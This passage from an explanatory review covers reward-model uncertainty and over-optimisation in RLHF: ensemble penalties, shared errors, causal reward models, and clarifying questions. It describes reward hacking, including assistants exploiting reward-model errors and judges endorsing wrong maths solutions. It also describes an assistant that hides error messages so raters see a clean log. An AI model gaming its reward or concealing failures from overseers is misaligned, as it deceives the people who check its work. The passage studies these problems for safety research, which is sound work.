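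Under reinforcement learning, taking the minimum of the reward models' scores or penalising their variance reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when the researchers also set λ to 0.01. With a single reward model and flipped labels, λ had to be 0.2, and performance suffered significantly. The λ term discourages every departure from the original model, whether or not the reward is in doubt, whereas the variance penalty discourages only answers on which the reward models disagree. Caution based on doubt therefore seems to prevent more over-optimisation for the same loss of performance, at least when another model stands in for the person.

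Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preferences. They used a larger reward model to judge how often the selected answer beat one from the original model. Each ensemble in this table contains five reward models from different pretraining runs.

| Task and size of reward models | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
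| Summaries, 3 billion parameters | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion parameters | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

Using several reward models worked better than using one, but simply averaging their scores usually did at least as well as the cautious rules. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual models' errors rather than from caution.

Penalising disagreement between reward models did not prevent over-optimisation in one experiment, and it did worse than averaging. When Eisenstein and colleagues lowered λ from 0.05 to 0.025 with the smallest reward models on the dialogue task, the larger model's score for the resulting assistant fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.75 to 1.22 with the mean of five reward models from separate pretraining runs, and from 1.70 to 0.64 with the mean minus the standard deviation.

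Doubt about a score does not by itself imply that the score should be lower. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive two opposite corrections:

optimistic score = λ × log(average of exp(r ÷ λ))

pessimistic score = −λ × log(average of exp(−r ÷ λ)).

The optimistic version comes from a Bayesian model in which exp(r ÷ λ) measures the probability that an answer is optimal. The pessimistic version comes from a model in which an adversary can make low rewards more probable but is penalised for each change. Suppose λ is 0.5 and an answer is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. Its average reward is 1, its optimistic score is 1.66 and its pessimistic score is 0.34. Given a choice between this answer and one certainly worth 1, an assistant would prefer the uncertain answer if it maximised the optimistic score, prefer the certain one if it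 maximised the pessimistic score, and be indifferent if it maximised the average. Hahami and colleagues show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all limits or approximations of the pessimistic formula, but they report no experiments.

### Errors that every model shares

A penalty on disagreement has no effect when all the reward models make the same mistake. In the dialogue data used by Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8 per cent of answers were lists, and lists were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about 50 per cent of the trained model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the researchers trained for overall quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when they trained for factual accuracy. The reward models in each ensemble were largely consistent in scoring these changes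 as improvements.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement misses such errors. Suppose each of J models makes an error c that all of them share, plus an independent error u of its own. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) ÷ J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) ÷ J.

If five reward models share an error with variance 1 and each also has an independent error with variance 1, the average score's error has a variance of 1.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If the variance of the shared error rises to 9, the variance of the average score's error rises to 9.2, but the expected disagreement stays at 0.8.

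Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot identify a shared error. If every model scores lists 2 points higher, lists may be better by 2 points, or every model may overrate them by 2. Both explanations fit all the scores, so designers need outside evidence of quality. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that training on the average of a large ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward if the models' errors are unbiased, but that averaging does not remove errors the models share.

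Shared errors also appear with other kinds of judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged another model's solutions to mathematics problems, and their combined judgement served as its reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

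*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal features lie far from those the fine-tuned model usually produces, rather than answers on which reward models disagree. It interprets this penalty as pessimism about regions where the reward model is unreliable. The penalty can apply to a strange answer even when every reward model scores it highly. But it also applies to good answers that are unfamiliar, much as the cautious robot in Lavaland would have avoided the pot of gold.

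Better measurement of uncertainty might help, but recent evidence is mostly about prediction. *RewardUQ* compares four methods, including ensembles and a Bayesian output layer, and finds that none is best in every case. The choice of starting model mattered more. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to give a range of plausible scores, and they give less weight to answers with wide ranges. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the model explained 79.4 per cent of the variation in ratings for the half of the answers it was surest about, against 77.0 per cent for the best rival method. The abstract also reports less reward hacking (exploitation of errors in the reward), but the reported experiments measure only how well the model predicts ratings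 in a fixed dataset. Pan and colleagues set the width of the ranges using data like the training data, and warn that a severe shift away from such data during reinforcement learning could make the ranges unreliable.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead looks for bad habits as they appear. In training for counselling and creative writing, patterns that the reward model scored highly spread to most responses and even to the assistant's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not stop this, but adding explicit penalties for them allowed longer training and produced better answers. The method can act only after the assistant has started to show a habit, so it does not make the assistant cautious beforehand.

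### Separating quality from what goes along with it

A reward model can learn to reward length if longer answers are usually better in its training data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate features that cause people to prefer an answer from features that merely accompany quality. The network splits its internal description of an answer into two parts and computes the score from the first part only. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the description to make that prediction fail. Limiting how much information the first part can carry helps keep out irrelevant details.

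The method predicted preferences somewhat better than its rivals. On mathematics problems from new sources, it was right 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 83.0 per cent for a standard reward model. After reinforcement learning with the method, the assistant solved 74.0 per cent of problems from the familiar sources, compared with 67.8 per cent with the standard reward model and 72.5 per cent with the best rival. The method's scores also hardly varied with answer length.

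Yang and colleagues then added a misleading feature, a stock opening phrase, to 80 per cent of preferred answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30 per cent of both kinds in the test data. Compared with training on clean data, this lowered the standard model's accuracy on the familiar dialogue data by 11.4 points and the new method's by only 1.7 points.

This shows that a reward model can resist a strong correlation, but the data still contained evidence against the phrase. If the researchers added it to each answer independently, about 4 per cent of training pairs had the phrase only on the rejected answer, and in another 32 per cent both answers had it or neither did. Had the phrase appeared in every preferred answer and no rejected one, the comparisons could not have shown whether people liked the phrase or the content. The method would still have produced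 a single score, and its inductive bias would have determined which of the two that score rewarded, as happened with the coin-seeking agents. The training objective favours features only for how well they predict preferences, and a perfectly correlated phrase predicts them as well as the real cause does.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Ambiguity can also arise because raters do not see everything the assistant does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without this command.

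The analysis assumes that raters form a belief about what happened and compare the expected values of what they see:

probability of preferring log o₁ to log o₂ = σ(w × (V(o₁) − V(o₂))).

V(o) is the average value of the events that could have produced log o, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is, and w measures how closely the rater's choices follow value. Suppose a rater who sees a successful log thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant used the hiding command. If a successful installation is worth 5 either way, V is 5. But V is also 5 if success is worth 95 with the command and −5 without it, because 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × (−5) = 5. Both reward functions predict the same ratings, but the second gives the assistant a strong incentive to hide errors.

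Lang and colleagues describe this ambiguity exactly. Even with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the rater's beliefs, the learner cannot rule out two kinds of error in the values it assigns to courses of events. One is a constant added to every value. The other is any set of changes that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the rater's belief, whatever the rater observes. Unlike the prompt-dependent constant, changes of the second kind can alter which policy is best. More ratings of the same logs would not remove this ambiguity, but showing some raters the full record could.

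The size of the ambiguity depends on the task. In a second example, the assistant chooses between a silent installation and one with a long log, and the ratings determine the values completely. Lang and colleagues tested a learner in two settings of each example. The learner never found the best policy when it ignored what raters could not see, but it did in three of the four settings when it modelled the raters' beliefs correctly. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity led it to hide errors. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues attributed to luck.

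Ignoring the raters' limited view is worse still, because the assistant then learns to make its work look good. Lang and colleagues prove that if this produces a policy that is not truly optimal, then compared with an optimal policy it must make raters overestimate its results more, give up real value so that they underestimate its results less, or both. They suggest, as future work, learners that act conservatively given the remaining ambiguity. Their own learner picks one reward function that fits, so it keeps no uncertainty about the reward that could make it cautious.

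### When an assistant asks a question

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table for Friday, and the assistant asks which Friday. An assistant can learn to ask such cautious-looking questions without being uncertain about the reward. A reward model scores a clarifying question like any other response. If raters preferred the question to a guess, it scores higher, and training makes the assistant ask more often. This can happen with a single reward model that has no measure of uncertainty, and raters who disliked questions could train the habit away.

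Reward uncertainty could lead an assistant to ask the same question for a different reason. Most of its reward models might favour booking at once while one rates that very badly. An assistant that used the worst score could then ask first, as the 1-of-20 agent did with unfamiliar pictures, while one that averaged the scores might book without asking.

The two kinds of caution also differ once the assistant is in use. After reinforcement learning, the assistant can run without its reward models, so disagreement among them can affect it only through what it learned in training. A system that generates several answers and scores them can still use the reward models, and could ask when they disagree about a new request.

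How often an assistant asks clarifying questions therefore cannot show why it asks them. A more informative experiment would keep the scores for clarifying questions and the average scores for direct answers fixed, and vary only how much the reward models disagree about the direct answers. If the assistant asked more often as disagreement grew, its caution would depend on reward uncertainty. If the rate stayed the same, it would probably be asking because training had rewarded questions.
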